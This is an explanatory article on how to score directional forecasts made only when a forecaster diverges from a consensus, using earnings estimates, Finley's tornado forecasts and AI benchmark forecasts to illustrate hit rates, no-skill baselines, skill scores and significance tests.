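# How to score directional forecasts that are issued only when they differ from the consensus

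## What is being scored when a forecaster says "higher than the consensus"?

A directional call forecasts only whether an outcome will fall above or below a stated value. Examples are "Apple will earn more per share than analysts expect" and "AI models will beat the survey median on this test". The stated value is usually a consensus, which is a reference forecast already published when the call is made, such as an average of analysts' estimates, a survey median, a crowd forecast or a market price. Some forecasters make directional calls only when their own evidence points well away from the consensus. They then report their hit rate, which is the number of correct calls divided by the number of calls issued.

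### A call on company earnings

Listed companies in the United States report their earnings per share every quarter, and analysts publish estimates beforehand. The consensus is the plain average of those estimates, however much they differ. Dhillon (2021), in *20 years of StarMine SmartEstimates, 20 years of outperformance*, quotes Joe Gatto, founder of the research firm StarMine, on looking up the computer maker Dell in 1995. The highest estimate was $4.14 a share, the lowest was $1.98, and the "consensus" was about $3.00.

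StarMine, now part of the data company LSEG, computes a second average from the same estimates. It gives more weight to recent estimates and to analysts with good records. This second average is the signal, the forecaster's own evidence or model output. The distance between signal and consensus is the divergence. Write S for the signal, C for the consensus and t for a threshold:

- divergence D = (S − C) / C
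- if D is above t, call "higher"
- if D is below −t, call "lower"
- otherwise, make no call.

The call is correct if the outcome falls on the same side of the consensus as the forecaster's estimate. StarMine sets the threshold for a call at a 2% difference between the estimate and the consensus, and Dhillon puts the hit rate beyond that threshold at about 70%.

The investment site Zacks works in a similar way. For Apple's report of July 30, 2026, its *Earnings ESP (Expected Surprise Prediction)* listed a signal of $1.93 against a consensus of $1.88, a divergence of 2.46% (Zacks rounds the dollar figures). With a 2% threshold, this would count as a call of "higher", while Amazon's signal of $1.82 against a consensus of $1.81 would fall below the threshold and produce no call.

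The same method applies to economic statistics. LSEG's *StarMine SmartEconomics model* gives the example of the number of jobs created in the United States in August 2021. Economists polled by Reuters expected 750,000 and the signal was 721,400, so the call was "lower". LSEG reports a hit rate of about 58% across several kinds of economic and financial forecast when it backtests the model on past data.

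A threshold is rarely the only filter. Each quarter the StarMine team names five companies that it expects to beat the consensus and five that it expects to fall short. Dhillon (2025) explains in *StarMine 2025 Q2 Earnings Forecast* that the team screens the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand large American companies, for divergences of at least 2%, then chooses by hand. Reasons for less confidence include a split between two highly rated analysts, a signal that rests on one or two fresh estimates, and a gap that comes only from rounding. The question pool is all the questions on which the team could have made a call, here one for each company in the index. Coverage is the share of the pool on which it made a call, here about 1%.

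A scorer also has to fix the date of the consensus, and the fair choice is the date the forecast was issued. Dhillon (2026), in *S&P 500 Earnings Insight*, notes that the analysts' average often moves towards StarMine's signal in the weeks before an announcement. Suppose the consensus for Apple had risen from $1.88 when the forecaster said "higher" to $1.92 by the day of the report, and Apple had then earned $1.90. The call would be right against the earlier consensus but wrong against the later one.

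### A call on AI progress

For AI, the outcome is often a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers test models. In a survey that opened in late 2024, 421 people forecast the best scores that AI would reach by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, the best score at the time of the survey was 24.5%, the median forecast was 60%, and the outcome was 72.6%. A forecaster who expected 70% would have said "higher" and been right. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the median forecast was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%, so a forecaster who said "higher" would have been wrong.

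The direction of a difference can be easier to establish than its size. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and corrected it after publication, which changed the error of every numerical forecast but left "higher" correct. However, scoring only direction ignores the margin. "Higher" would have earned one hit on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, where the outcome exceeded the median by 0.7 points, and one hit on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where it exceeded the median by 20 points.

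Whether a call of "higher" is right can depend on which consensus it is compared with. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives median forecasts from three groups for the longest "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR would report by the end of 2026. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI model completes with 80% success. The median was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 3 hours among the public. In May 2026 METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. Because the record cannot fall, a call of "higher" than the public's median was already correct, while the same call against the experts' median was still undecided.

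Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had forecast 6 hours for this quantity, while most of the panel expected about 3. Those two numbers imply a call of "higher", but a reader who sees only the call can't recover the 6-hour forecast from it.

### What the forecaster has claimed

A median forecast marks the value that, in the forecaster's view, the outcome is as likely to exceed as not. Somebody who says "higher" against a median therefore claims that the probability of landing above it is more than one half:

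P(outcome > C) > 1/2

That is the whole content of the call. It carries no size and no confidence.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey of 421, published percentiles for her 2026 forecast of METR's time horizon at 50% success, a looser standard than the 80% above. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile 15 hours and her 80th percentile around 40 hours, so she saw an 80% chance of more than 15 hours. She could have said "higher" with 80% confidence if the consensus had been 15 hours, but with little better than even odds if it had been 23 hours. A reader given only the word "higher" could not tell how confident she was.

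The claim can be weaker still when the consensus is an average of analysts' estimates rather than a median. Dhillon (2024), in *StarMine 24Q1 Russell 1000 Earnings Surprise Results*, reports that S&P 500 companies beat the consensus 68.5% of the time and missed it 15.8% of the time from late 2011 to the end of 2023. Because beats were so much more common than misses, a correct call of "higher" is weaker evidence of skill than it would be if the two were equally likely. The remaining outcomes, about 16%, matched the consensus, and a scorer should decide beforehand how to count them.

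### The two-by-two table and its missing row

Leaving ties aside, every call falls into one of four cells.

| | Outcome above consensus | Outcome below consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Called "higher" | a (correct) | b (wrong) |
| Called "lower" | c (wrong) | d (correct) |

The hit rate is (a + d) / (a + b + c + d).

Meteorologists have long used a table like this for yes-or-no forecasts, but they use "hit rate" for a different fraction. The Australian weather and climate research body CAWCR illustrates it with an invented year of rain forecasts. The forecaster predicted rain on 120 days, and it rained on 82 of them. It also rained on 23 of the 245 days forecast to be dry. The meteorologists' hit rate is the share of rainy days that were correctly forecast, 82 out of 105, or 78%. The share of rain forecasts that came true is 82 out of 120, or 68%. The share of all forecasts, rain and dry, that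 were correct is 304 out of 365, or 83%. All three figures are legitimate, but from here on "hit rate" means the last one, as it does for StarMine and LSEG.

The rain forecaster gave an answer every day, so two rows cover the whole year. A selective forecaster needs a third row for questions without a call. Let e be the number of those questions whose outcome landed above the consensus and f the number that landed below. Coverage is then (a + b + c + d) / (a + b + c + d + e + f), and the share of all outcomes that landed above the consensus is (a + c + e) / (a + b + c + d + e + f). The hit rate uses neither e nor f. When forecasters publish only their calls, readers don't know e and f, so they cannot calculate coverage or the share of outcomes above the consensus.

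### Probabilities and how to score them

The usual remedy for a directional call with no stated confidence is to add a probability. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that a benchmark score will beat the consensus tells us which side they favour and how strongly. One outcome can't show whether the 80% was right, but over many such forecasts, about 80% of the events should happen.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a way to score such statements, because he worried that weather forecasters were playing the scoring system instead of predicting the weather. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. (Brier's own formula counted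 both the event and its opposite, so his figures are twice as large.)

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score, where lower is better, is strictly proper. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, class counting hits, the "zero-one score", as proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who must answer every question and believes 70% expects the same number of hits whether they report 51% or 99%, so they have a reason to name the side they think is more likely but not to report their confidence honestly.

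### The ten-call example

In an invented example, a forecaster follows 50 questions about AI progress, each with a published consensus. AI progresses faster than the consensus predicted on 35 of them and slower on the other 15. The forecaster makes ten calls. Nine are "faster", of which eight are right, and one is "slower", which is wrong.

| | Outcome beat the consensus | Outcome fell short | Total |
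|---|---|---|---|
| Called "faster" | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Called "slower" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No call | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The forecaster got eight of ten calls right, a hit rate of 80%, and announces the record as "80% accurate". The arithmetic is correct, but the forecaster leaves out the third row and the coverage, which is only 20%. A meteorologist asked for the hit rate on "faster" would divide 8 by 35 and answer 23%. A Brier score can't be computed because the forecaster attached no probabilities to the calls.

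*Starmine Scores 80% Right In Q1 Earnings Surprise Forecast* (Raman, 2016) is a real headline of this kind. In July 2016, StarMine's team reported that eight of its ten picks for the first quarter had gone the predicted way. That team had at least split its picks evenly between beats and misses, whereas the invented forecaster said "faster" nine times out of ten.

To judge whether the invented forecaster has any skill, a reader still needs to know what somebody with no knowledge of AI would have scored on the same questions, why the forecaster made calls on these ten questions and not the other 40, and whether other records went unpublished. Ten calls may also be too few to tell skill from luck. StarMine's ten picks, for example, scored 90% for the first quarter of 2024 and 60% for the first quarter of 2025.

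## What hit rate would a forecaster with no skill get?

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts and forecast twice a day whether each would have a tornado. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives Finley's results for March to May.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
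|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, a hit rate of 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

Finley did know something about tornadoes, however. A tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and fewer than 1% of his "no tornado" forecasts. He still had a lower hit rate than the constant forecast because a hit rate counts a false alarm and a missed tornado as equally bad. Compared with always forecasting "no tornado", his 100 tornado forecasts gained him 28 hits and lost him 72.

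The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better score that November. Suppose an infallible forecaster makes a share i of the forecasts, and somebody who says "tornado" at random, with probability r, makes the rest. Together they would forecast a share i + (1 − i)r of the tornadoes. They would also raise a false alarm on a share (1 − i)r of the occasions without one. Subtracting the second share from the first leaves i, which is Peirce's skill score. For Finley it is

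28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Finley did as well as someone who had perfect foresight on 52% of occasions and guessed on the rest. Anyone who always gives the same forecast scores zero, because the two shares are then both 1 or both 0. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026), a proposal for scoring weather forecasts, notes that random forecasts also score zero on average.

### The no-skill rate

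Gilbert also worked out how many hits a forecaster should expect from luck. Let q be the share of calls that say "faster" and b the base rate, here the share of outcomes that beat the consensus. If the calls have no connection with the outcomes, call and outcome are both "faster" with probability qb and both "slower" with probability (1 − q)(1 − b). The hit rate to expect is therefore

no-skill rate = qb + (1 − q)(1 − b)

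In the ten-call example, 90% of the calls were "faster" and 70% of the outcomes in the question pool beat the consensus. A forecaster who assigned nine "faster" calls and one "slower" call at random to questions in the pool would have an expected hit rate of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The forecaster's 80% hit rate is 14 percentage points above this no-skill rate, compared with 30 points above a 50% baseline.

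The same formula can be written as 50% + 2(q − ½)(b − ½), so it gives 50% only if the calls or the outcomes split evenly. With a base rate of 70%, a forecaster with no skill gets 50% by splitting calls evenly, 70% by always saying "faster", and 34% by saying "slower" nine times out of ten.

Ties lower the no-skill rate if they count as wrong calls. Under that rule, if StarMine's evenly split picks came from a pool with the S&P 500's rates of beats (68.5%) and misses (15.8%), blind picks would score 0.5 × 68.5% + 0.5 × 15.8%, or about 42%. An 80% hit rate from evenly split picks is therefore more impressive than 80% from nine calls of "faster" and one of "slower".

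The formula gives 94.7% for Finley, who beat it by less than two points out of a possible 5.3. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, compare the number of correct forecasts a forecaster owes to skill with the number a perfect forecaster would owe to skill. Finley would have got about 2,655.6 forecasts right by chance, so he owed 52.4 to skill. A perfect forecaster would have said "tornado" 51 times and got all 2,803 forecasts right, 100.1 more than expected by chance with that mix of forecasts. The ratio of 52.4 to 100.1 is 0.523, the same as Peirce's score. Finley's tornado forecasts were correct 28 times, about 15 times the number expected by chance.

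### Where a lopsided base rate comes from

A modest error in the consensus is enough to produce a base rate near 70%. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the consensus C lies half a standard deviation below its centre. Then

P(outcome > C) = Φ(0.5) = 0.69

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A constant call of "faster" gets 69% without any knowledge of the individual questions. If the consensus is too low by a quarter of a standard deviation, the constant call gets 60%, and if it is too low by a full standard deviation, 84%.

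An error of this size is hard to detect from a single question. If the consensus for a benchmark score is 60% and outcomes scatter around 65% with a standard deviation of 10 points, nearly a third of outcomes still fall below the consensus. Detecting the error takes many questions, and the consensus must be too low on most of them for the same reason, such as a shared assumption that progress will slow down.

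The base rate can also be lopsided when the consensus is unbiased. If the consensus is a mean and the outcomes are skewed, a few very large outcomes pull the mean above the median. For example, if a quantity's logarithm has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, only 31% of outcomes exceed the mean, so a constant call of "slower" would have a hit rate of 69%. This matters for quantities that grow by doubling, such as the length of task an AI model can complete.

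### Testing whether calls and outcomes are connected

Economists ran into the same problem with people who forecast whether shares would do better than safe securities. Over most long periods shares do better, so a permanent optimist has a good hit rate. Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance Part II*, devised a test that gives the optimist no credit. Applied to calls against a consensus, it works like this:

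1. Divide the questions by outcome. Let N₁ be the number that fell below the consensus, N₂ the number that landed above it, and N the total.
2. Let p₁ be the probability of a correct call when the outcome falls below, and p₂ the probability of a correct call when it lands above.
3. A forecaster with no skill has p₁ + p₂ = 1. Somebody who says "lower" 30% of the time whatever is going to happen is right on 30% of the outcomes below the consensus and 70% of those above it.
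4. Count the calls of "lower" (n) and how many of them were right (n₁). If the calls were dealt out at random, the probability that exactly x of them would be right is C(N₁, x) × C(N₂, n − x) / C(N, n), where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N.
5. Add up the probabilities for n₁ and every higher number. If the sum is small, below 5% for example, reject the idea that the forecaster has no skill.

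Suppose a second forecaster answers ten questions, and seven outcomes beat the consensus while three fall short. The forecaster says "faster" seven times and "slower" three times, and two of the three "slower" calls are right, which also makes eight hits out of ten. Three "slower" calls can be placed on ten questions in 120 ways. One gets all three right and 21 get exactly two right, so the probability of doing at least this well by luck is 22/120, or 18%.

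For this forecaster, the sample versions of p₁ and p₂ are 2/3 and 6/7. Their sum is 1.52, and subtracting 1 gives Peirce's skill score, 0.52. In the original ten-call example, the forecaster called "faster" on the one outcome that fell short and correctly called eight of the nine that beat the consensus, so the sum is 0 + 8/9 = 0.89. Because this is below 1, the calls on those ten questions show no connection with outcomes in the right direction, although a single "slower" call leaves very little to test.

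Henriksson and Merton's test needs no assumption about how returns are distributed, but it does need every forecast. They also assume that the probability of a correct call does not depend on how far apart the two returns turn out to be, which would not hold for a forecaster who is right mainly about big surprises. They recommend looking only for sums above 1. Reliably wrong forecasts could also be useful, since one could do the opposite, but a forecaster with that much information would presumably notice and reverse them.

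They warn against the simpler test of comparing the hit rate with 50%, which is valid only if the forecaster is equally good at calling both sides. Otherwise, a forecaster who always says that shares will win, "like a stopped clock", can pass it just because shares usually win.

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, start from the hit rate instead. They subtract the hit rate expected from unconnected calls and divide the difference by its standard error. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, write out the expected hit rate, and it is the no-skill formula above, with q and b taken from the same calls and outcomes. For T questions the statistic is

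PT = (hit rate − no-skill rate) / √V

V = 4q(1 − q)b(1 − b)(1/T − 1/T²)

If a forecaster has no skill and the sample is large, PT follows a standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 1.64 about 5% of the time. For the second forecaster, the no-skill hit rate is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 and √V is 0.126, so PT is 0.22/0.126 = 1.75. The normal distribution gives a probability of about 4% for a value at least that high, but the exact count gave 18%. The normal approximation is poor with ten questions, and relying on it here would lead a reader to infer skill from weak evidence.

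Neither test can show skill in a forecaster who always says "faster". In the Henriksson-Merton test, p₁ is 0 and p₂ is 1, so their sum is 1 however many outcomes beat the consensus. In the Pesaran-Timmermann test, the hit rate equals the no-skill rate and V is zero, so the statistic is zero divided by zero. The statistic is also undefined if every outcome falls on the same side of the consensus, because calls cannot then be compared across two kinds of outcome.

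Both tests also treat the questions as independent. *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation* (Blaskowitz and Herwartz, 2014) reports that tests of this kind reject the no-skill hypothesis much too often when successive observations are correlated. Questions about AI benchmarks call for caution because one strong new model can push several scores above their consensus in the same week.

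### A model that lost to "always up"

In *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, Cheung (2026) describes finding the base-rate problem while adapting TimesFM, a pretrained time-series forecasting model, to share prices. The stated value in these calls is the current price, not a consensus. An early version appeared to predict with about 80% accuracy whether a price would rise or fall. The accuracy of later versions, one for each industry sector, dropped towards 50%. Cheung concluded that the 80% was suspect, even though the drop looked like a step backwards.

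It came from only about 45 test windows. Cheung recreated the conditions on a much larger set of shares, training a model on data from 2014 to 2023 and testing it on 2024 to 2026. Over 128 trading days, on shares left out of training, the rule "always up" was right 70.4% of the time and the model 62.6%. Cheung defines excess accuracy as the model's hit rate minus the constant rule's on the same windows, which here was −7.8 percentage points. At horizons of 8 to 64 days, the model trailed by 10 to 13 points.

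One test period could be unusual, so Cheung's main benchmark uses a walk-forward design, which imitates forecasting in real time. The first model trains on data from 2005 to 2019, the following period is used to decide when to stop training, and the test covers 2020 to 2022. Each of the next two rounds adds two years to the training data and moves the test forward by two years, so the last test covers 2024 to the start of 2026. No model is trained or chosen using data from its own test period. Cheung also held back about a fifth of the stocks in the S&P 500 and about a quarter of those in the NASDAQ-100, a technology-heavy index.

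Excess accuracy on those shares, in percentage points, is listed below. "Adapted" is one model trained on all the other shares in the index, and "original" is TimesFM without extra training.

| Horizon in trading days | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ-100, adapted | +3.6 | +6.1 | −2.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −8.1 |
| NASDAQ-100, original | −4.7 | −0.7 | −5.3 | −1.7 | −6.2 | −1.1 | −15.1 |
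| S&P 500, adapted | +0.4 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +1.9 | −0.5 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| S&P 500, original | −2.4 | −2.2 | −7.4 | −2.8 | −8.0 | −5.9 | −12.5 |

The adapted model's results are compatible with zero at every horizon, including the +6.1. The six-month figures are the least certain, because each test period had only 3 to 20 windows in which just one of the model and the constant rule was right. Cheung claims no statistical significance for the six-month figures.

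The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage in two ways. First, Cheung used the companies that are in the indices today, which leaves out those that did badly enough to drop out. This raises the share of rising prices, which helps "always up" more than a model that sometimes predicts "down". Second, excess accuracy is a stricter measure than the distance from the no-skill rate. With a base rate of 70.4%, a model that predicted "up" at random on 81% of windows would also be right 62.6% of the time, while one that predicted "up" less often would need some information to reach the same figure. Finley's forecasts, for example, had negative excess accuracy but a positive skill score. Cheung's result shows that always predicting "up" would have produced more correct calls than following the model, but it is weaker evidence that the model's calls contained no information.

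### Which baseline to use

A skill score expresses a hit rate relative to a baseline. *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods, I* (2016), a study of forecasts of solar eruptions, gives the general form:

skill score = (accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (perfect accuracy − baseline accuracy)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and a forecaster who only matches the baseline scores 0. The ten-call record's score depends heavily on the baseline.

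| Baseline | Expected hit rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| A coin | 50% | 0.60 |
| The same mix of calls, dealt at random over the pool | 66% | 0.41 |
| Always "faster", at the pool's base rate | 70% | 0.33 |
| Always "faster", on the same ten questions | 90% | −1.00 |

The comparison in the last row is so harsh because the outcome beat the consensus on nine of the ten questions the forecaster called. If finding those questions took knowledge, the forecaster deserves credit for it, and the pool's base rate is the better comparison. If anyone could see that the consensus on them was out of date, the last row is fairer. A scorer can't tell which is true from the hit rate alone and needs to know how the forecaster chose the questions.

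A coin flip is the right baseline only when the base rate is close to 50% or the forecaster splits the calls evenly. The random mix tests whether calls and outcomes are connected. The constant call helps decide whether to use the forecaster at all, but researchers still leave it out. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) re-examined models that predict whether people want a room warmer or cooler. Always predicting the most common answer beat every published approach on one dataset and did about as well as they did on another. One of the original papers had not included that comparison.

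Another simple rule, persistence, repeats the last outcome, so it predicts "faster" if the previous question of the same kind beat the consensus. It can do well when surprises come in runs. Sitthiyot and Holasut (2023), in *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts*, name persistence and random forecasts as the usual benchmarks for directional skill. They scored three Thai institutions on the direction of economic growth and inflation between 2001 and 2021, using a scale on which random forecasts score zero, and found them somewhat skilful. When an outcome also had to fall within a narrow band around the forecast, the institutions did little better than intelligent guessing.

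For AI progress, the hardest simple baseline to beat is probably trend extrapolation. This method fits a line to recent benchmark scores, extends it to the question's resolution date, and predicts whichever side of the consensus the line ends on. It requires a spreadsheet but no expertise. A forecaster who does no better than this baseline may still have been right when the experts were wrong, which was useful to anyone who hadn't extrapolated the trend, but readers who can do that themselves have no reason to pay for the forecasts.

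In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle derived a skill score that compares the hit rate with the no-skill rate, then dismissed it. According to Murphy, he thought that a single percentage covering both tornado and no-tornado forecasts was worthless, and that removing the part due to chance only made this harder to see. The meteorologist Wladimir Köppen preferred to publish the whole table of forecasts and outcomes. This is still practical, since a table with four cells takes up little more space than a percentage, and readers can calculate any of these scores from it.

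### Is it fair to use a base rate known only afterwards?

It seems unfair to compare a forecaster with a rule chosen after seeing the results. Nobody could have known in advance that outcomes would beat the consensus on 35 of the 50 questions, and a forecaster who said "faster" when the experts expected something slower made a judgement and was right. H. H. Clayton objected to Gilbert's score on similar grounds in 1889 and argued that the comparison should use frequencies from an earlier period. Murphy agrees that same-period frequencies underestimate skill, because the forecaster gets no credit for recognising that the new period will differ from the old one.

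The objection is weaker when the constant rule was obvious beforehand. A forecaster could follow the rule "never a tornado" knowing only that tornadoes are rare, without knowing that the rate would be 1.8%. Similarly, an investor in 2020 could expect more rises than falls without knowing the next six years of share prices. Hindsight is a problem when it was unclear in advance which outcome would be more common.

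It also matters how much of a record comes from leaning to one side. The ten-call forecaster's hit rate was 30 points above a coin flip's. Saying "faster" most of the time, in a period when most outcomes were faster, accounts for 16 of those points, and the other 14 are more than that lean alone would explain. The 16 points may reflect a real insight that the consensus was too low. But it is a single insight, however many calls repeat it, and it doesn't help a reader predict which questions will be the exceptions.

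A scorer can avoid hindsight by estimating the base rate from earlier questions, as weather forecasters already do. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) describes the usual no-skill comparison as the share of rainy days in a period before the first forecast being evaluated. For AI questions, the scorer would take comparable questions that had resolved before the call and count how many beat their consensus. If 12 out of 20 did, the base rate is 60% and the no-skill rate for nine "faster" calls and one "slower" call is 58%, which is 22 points below the ten-call record. If 16 out of 20 did, the no-skill rate is 74%, only 6 points below the record.

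The estimate can be updated before every call. When there are few earlier questions, adding one imaginary outcome on each side is a simple precaution, so that three beats out of four give 4/6, or 67%, instead of 75%. Without skill, the expected score is the current estimate for a "faster" call and one minus the estimate for a "slower" call. The sum of these scores over all calls is the expected number of hits. The matching constant rule calls whichever side has been more common so far.

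Earlier base rates can mislead too. Survey participants who learn that their forecasts were too low last year may raise them, and always calling "faster" then stops working. The earlier questions should also have the same kind of consensus as the new ones, because experts and the public may be wrong by different amounts. It therefore helps to report the result against both base rates. If "faster" was correct on 60% of earlier questions and 70% of current ones, the ten-call forecaster is 22 points above the first no-skill rate and 14 above the second. The 8-point difference is the credit that the first comparison includes for leaning towards "faster" just as faster outcomes became more common.

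## Does being right against the consensus mean being more accurate than it?

No, a directional call can be right even if the signal overshoots badly. Suppose the consensus for a benchmark score is 60%, the signal is 90% and the outcome is 62%. The call of "higher" is correct, but the signal missed by 28 points and the consensus by only 2. A simple model shows that most of the correct calls in a good record can be cases like this.

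### A model of signal and consensus

The model comes from Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, a study of how stock analysts combine their own evidence with what everybody knows. The consensus c and the signal y both equal the outcome z plus an error:

- c = z + u
- y = z + v

The errors u and v are independent and normally distributed around zero, so the consensus does not lean to one side as it did in the previous section. The precision of a forecast is one over the variance of its error. If P is the precision of the signal and Q that of the consensus, the signal's relative precision is

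h = P / (P + Q)

When h is 0.5, the signal and the consensus are equally accurate. When h is 0.1, the signal's error variance is nine times the consensus's, so its typical error is three times as large.

Somebody who knows both numbers, and has no other information about the outcome, gets the smallest expected squared error from a weighted average:

efficient forecast = hy + (1 − h)c

With h = 0.1, this forecast moves a tenth of the way from the consensus to the signal, for example from 60% to 63% when the signal is 90%. Its error variance is 1/(P + Q), which is 1 − h times that of the consensus. A signal with h = 0.1 can therefore cut the consensus's squared error by only 10%, and its typical error by about 5%.

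### The hit rate across all questions

Suppose the forecaster makes a call on every question. If the signal is closer to the outcome than the consensus is, the call must be right, because the signal has to lie on the outcome's side of the consensus. If the signal is further away, the call is right when the two errors have opposite signs, so that the signal overshoots the outcome, and wrong when they have the same sign. With independent, symmetric errors, each happens half the time. So

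hit rate = 1/2 + 1/2 × P(signal is closer than consensus)

To find the chance that the signal is closer, plot the two errors as a point on a plane and scale each axis so that its error has a standard deviation of 1. The points then scatter evenly in every direction. Those where the signal is closer fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of 2 arcsin(√h), out of a full circle of 2π. Their share of the circle is 2 arcsin(√h)/π, which gives

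hit rate = 1/2 + arcsin(√h)/π

For h = 0.1 the hit rate is 60%. The signal is closer to the outcome than the consensus is on only 20% of questions. On another 40% it is on the correct side of the consensus but overshoots the outcome by enough to be further away. For h = 0.5 the hit rate is 75%, which under these assumptions is what a forecaster who calls every question needs to match the consensus's accuracy.

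### One hit rate, many levels of accuracy

A forecaster may publish something other than the raw signal y. Let k be the weight they actually give y, so that the published forecast is f = ky + (1 − k)c, where c is the consensus. Any positive k puts f on the same side of c as y, so the hit rate depends only on h, as Chen and Jiang prove.

Accuracy does depend on the weight k. Suppose h = 0.1 and the consensus has a mean squared error of 1. A forecaster who uses the efficient weight, k = 0.1, has an error of 0.9. The error rises to 1.0 at k = 0.2, equal to that of the consensus, and to 2.5 at k = 0.5. A forecaster who publishes the raw signal (k = 1) has an error of 9. All four forecasters have a hit rate of 60%. In general, the published forecast is more accurate than the consensus only if k is less than twice h.

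Exaggeration can still affect the hit rate indirectly. If a call is made whenever the forecast differs from the consensus by a fixed amount, say 2%, a forecaster who overweights the signal will make calls on weaker evidence.

### Why larger divergences give a higher hit rate

Given the signal and the consensus, the outcome is normally distributed around the efficient forecast with standard deviation 1/√(P + Q). The efficient forecast lies hD from the consensus, where D is the plain difference y − c. If D is positive, the chance that the outcome lands above the consensus is Φ(hD√(P + Q)). The standard deviation of D is √(1/P + 1/Q). For a divergence of t such standard deviations, in either direction, the expression simplifies to

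hit rate at divergence t = Φ(t√(h/(1 − h)))

With h = 0.1, the square root is 1/3, and the hit rate is 63% at one standard deviation, 75% at two, and 84% at three.

| Relative precision h | Signal's error variance (consensus = 1) | Signal closer than consensus | Hit rate, all questions | Hit rate at t = 2 | Largest possible cut in consensus's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 6% | 53% | 58% | 1% |
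| 0.1 | 9 | 20% | 60% | 75% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 30% | 65% | 84% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 75% | 98% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 70% | 85% | over 99.9% | 80% |

A forecaster can thus raise the hit rate by raising the threshold, without learning anything new or bringing the signal closer to the outcome. At two standard deviations, the h = 0.1 signal is on the correct side 75% of the time but closer to the outcome than the consensus only 0.4% of the time. A large divergence is good evidence that the consensus is off in that direction, but also a sign that the signal has overshot by a wide margin.

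The ten-call forecaster had a hit rate of 80% and a coverage of 20%. If the consensus had been unbiased, a signal with h = 0.2, which has four times the consensus's error variance, would be expected to do as well by calling only the 20% of questions where it diverged most from the consensus. In the example, most outcomes beat the consensus and most calls were "faster", so an even noisier signal could have produced the same record.

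### Shared errors

The model's weakest assumption is that the errors are independent, because forecasters read the same news and may make the same mistakes. In *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, Clements (2022) allows for this with an illustrative model where every forecaster's private signal contains both a common error and an individual one.

A shared error moves the signal and the consensus together, so their divergence carries no information about it. When the two are equally accurate, the hit rate is 75% if their errors are independent, 67% if a shared error accounts for half of each one's error variance, and 57% if it accounts for nine tenths.

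A signal can therefore have a modest hit rate and still be at least as accurate as the consensus. StarMine's signal, a reweighted average of the same estimates as the consensus, is probably an example. Chen and Jiang point out that their analysis still holds when errors are correlated, provided y stands for the part of the forecaster's evidence that is independent of the consensus. Relative precision then measures how much the forecaster can add to the consensus, which may be little even if their own forecast is excellent.

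### A stale consensus

A survey median can be months old when a forecaster makes a call. Suppose public news since the survey would let anyone halve the consensus's error variance. A forecaster who reads the news and knows nothing else will be right 75% of the time against the old median. The same forecaster would not differ from an updated consensus, and so would make no call.

Even a fresh consensus can lag behind the evidence. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) examined professional forecasts of 16 economic and financial variables. For most of the variables, when the average forecast had just risen, the outcome tended to be higher still, so the average had underreacted. Individual forecasters, however, usually revised too far. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that each forecaster overreacts to their own information but does not see everyone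 else's, so the average moves too little for all the information taken together. Someone who predicts an outcome above the consensus after every upward revision should then be right more often than not, even without private information.

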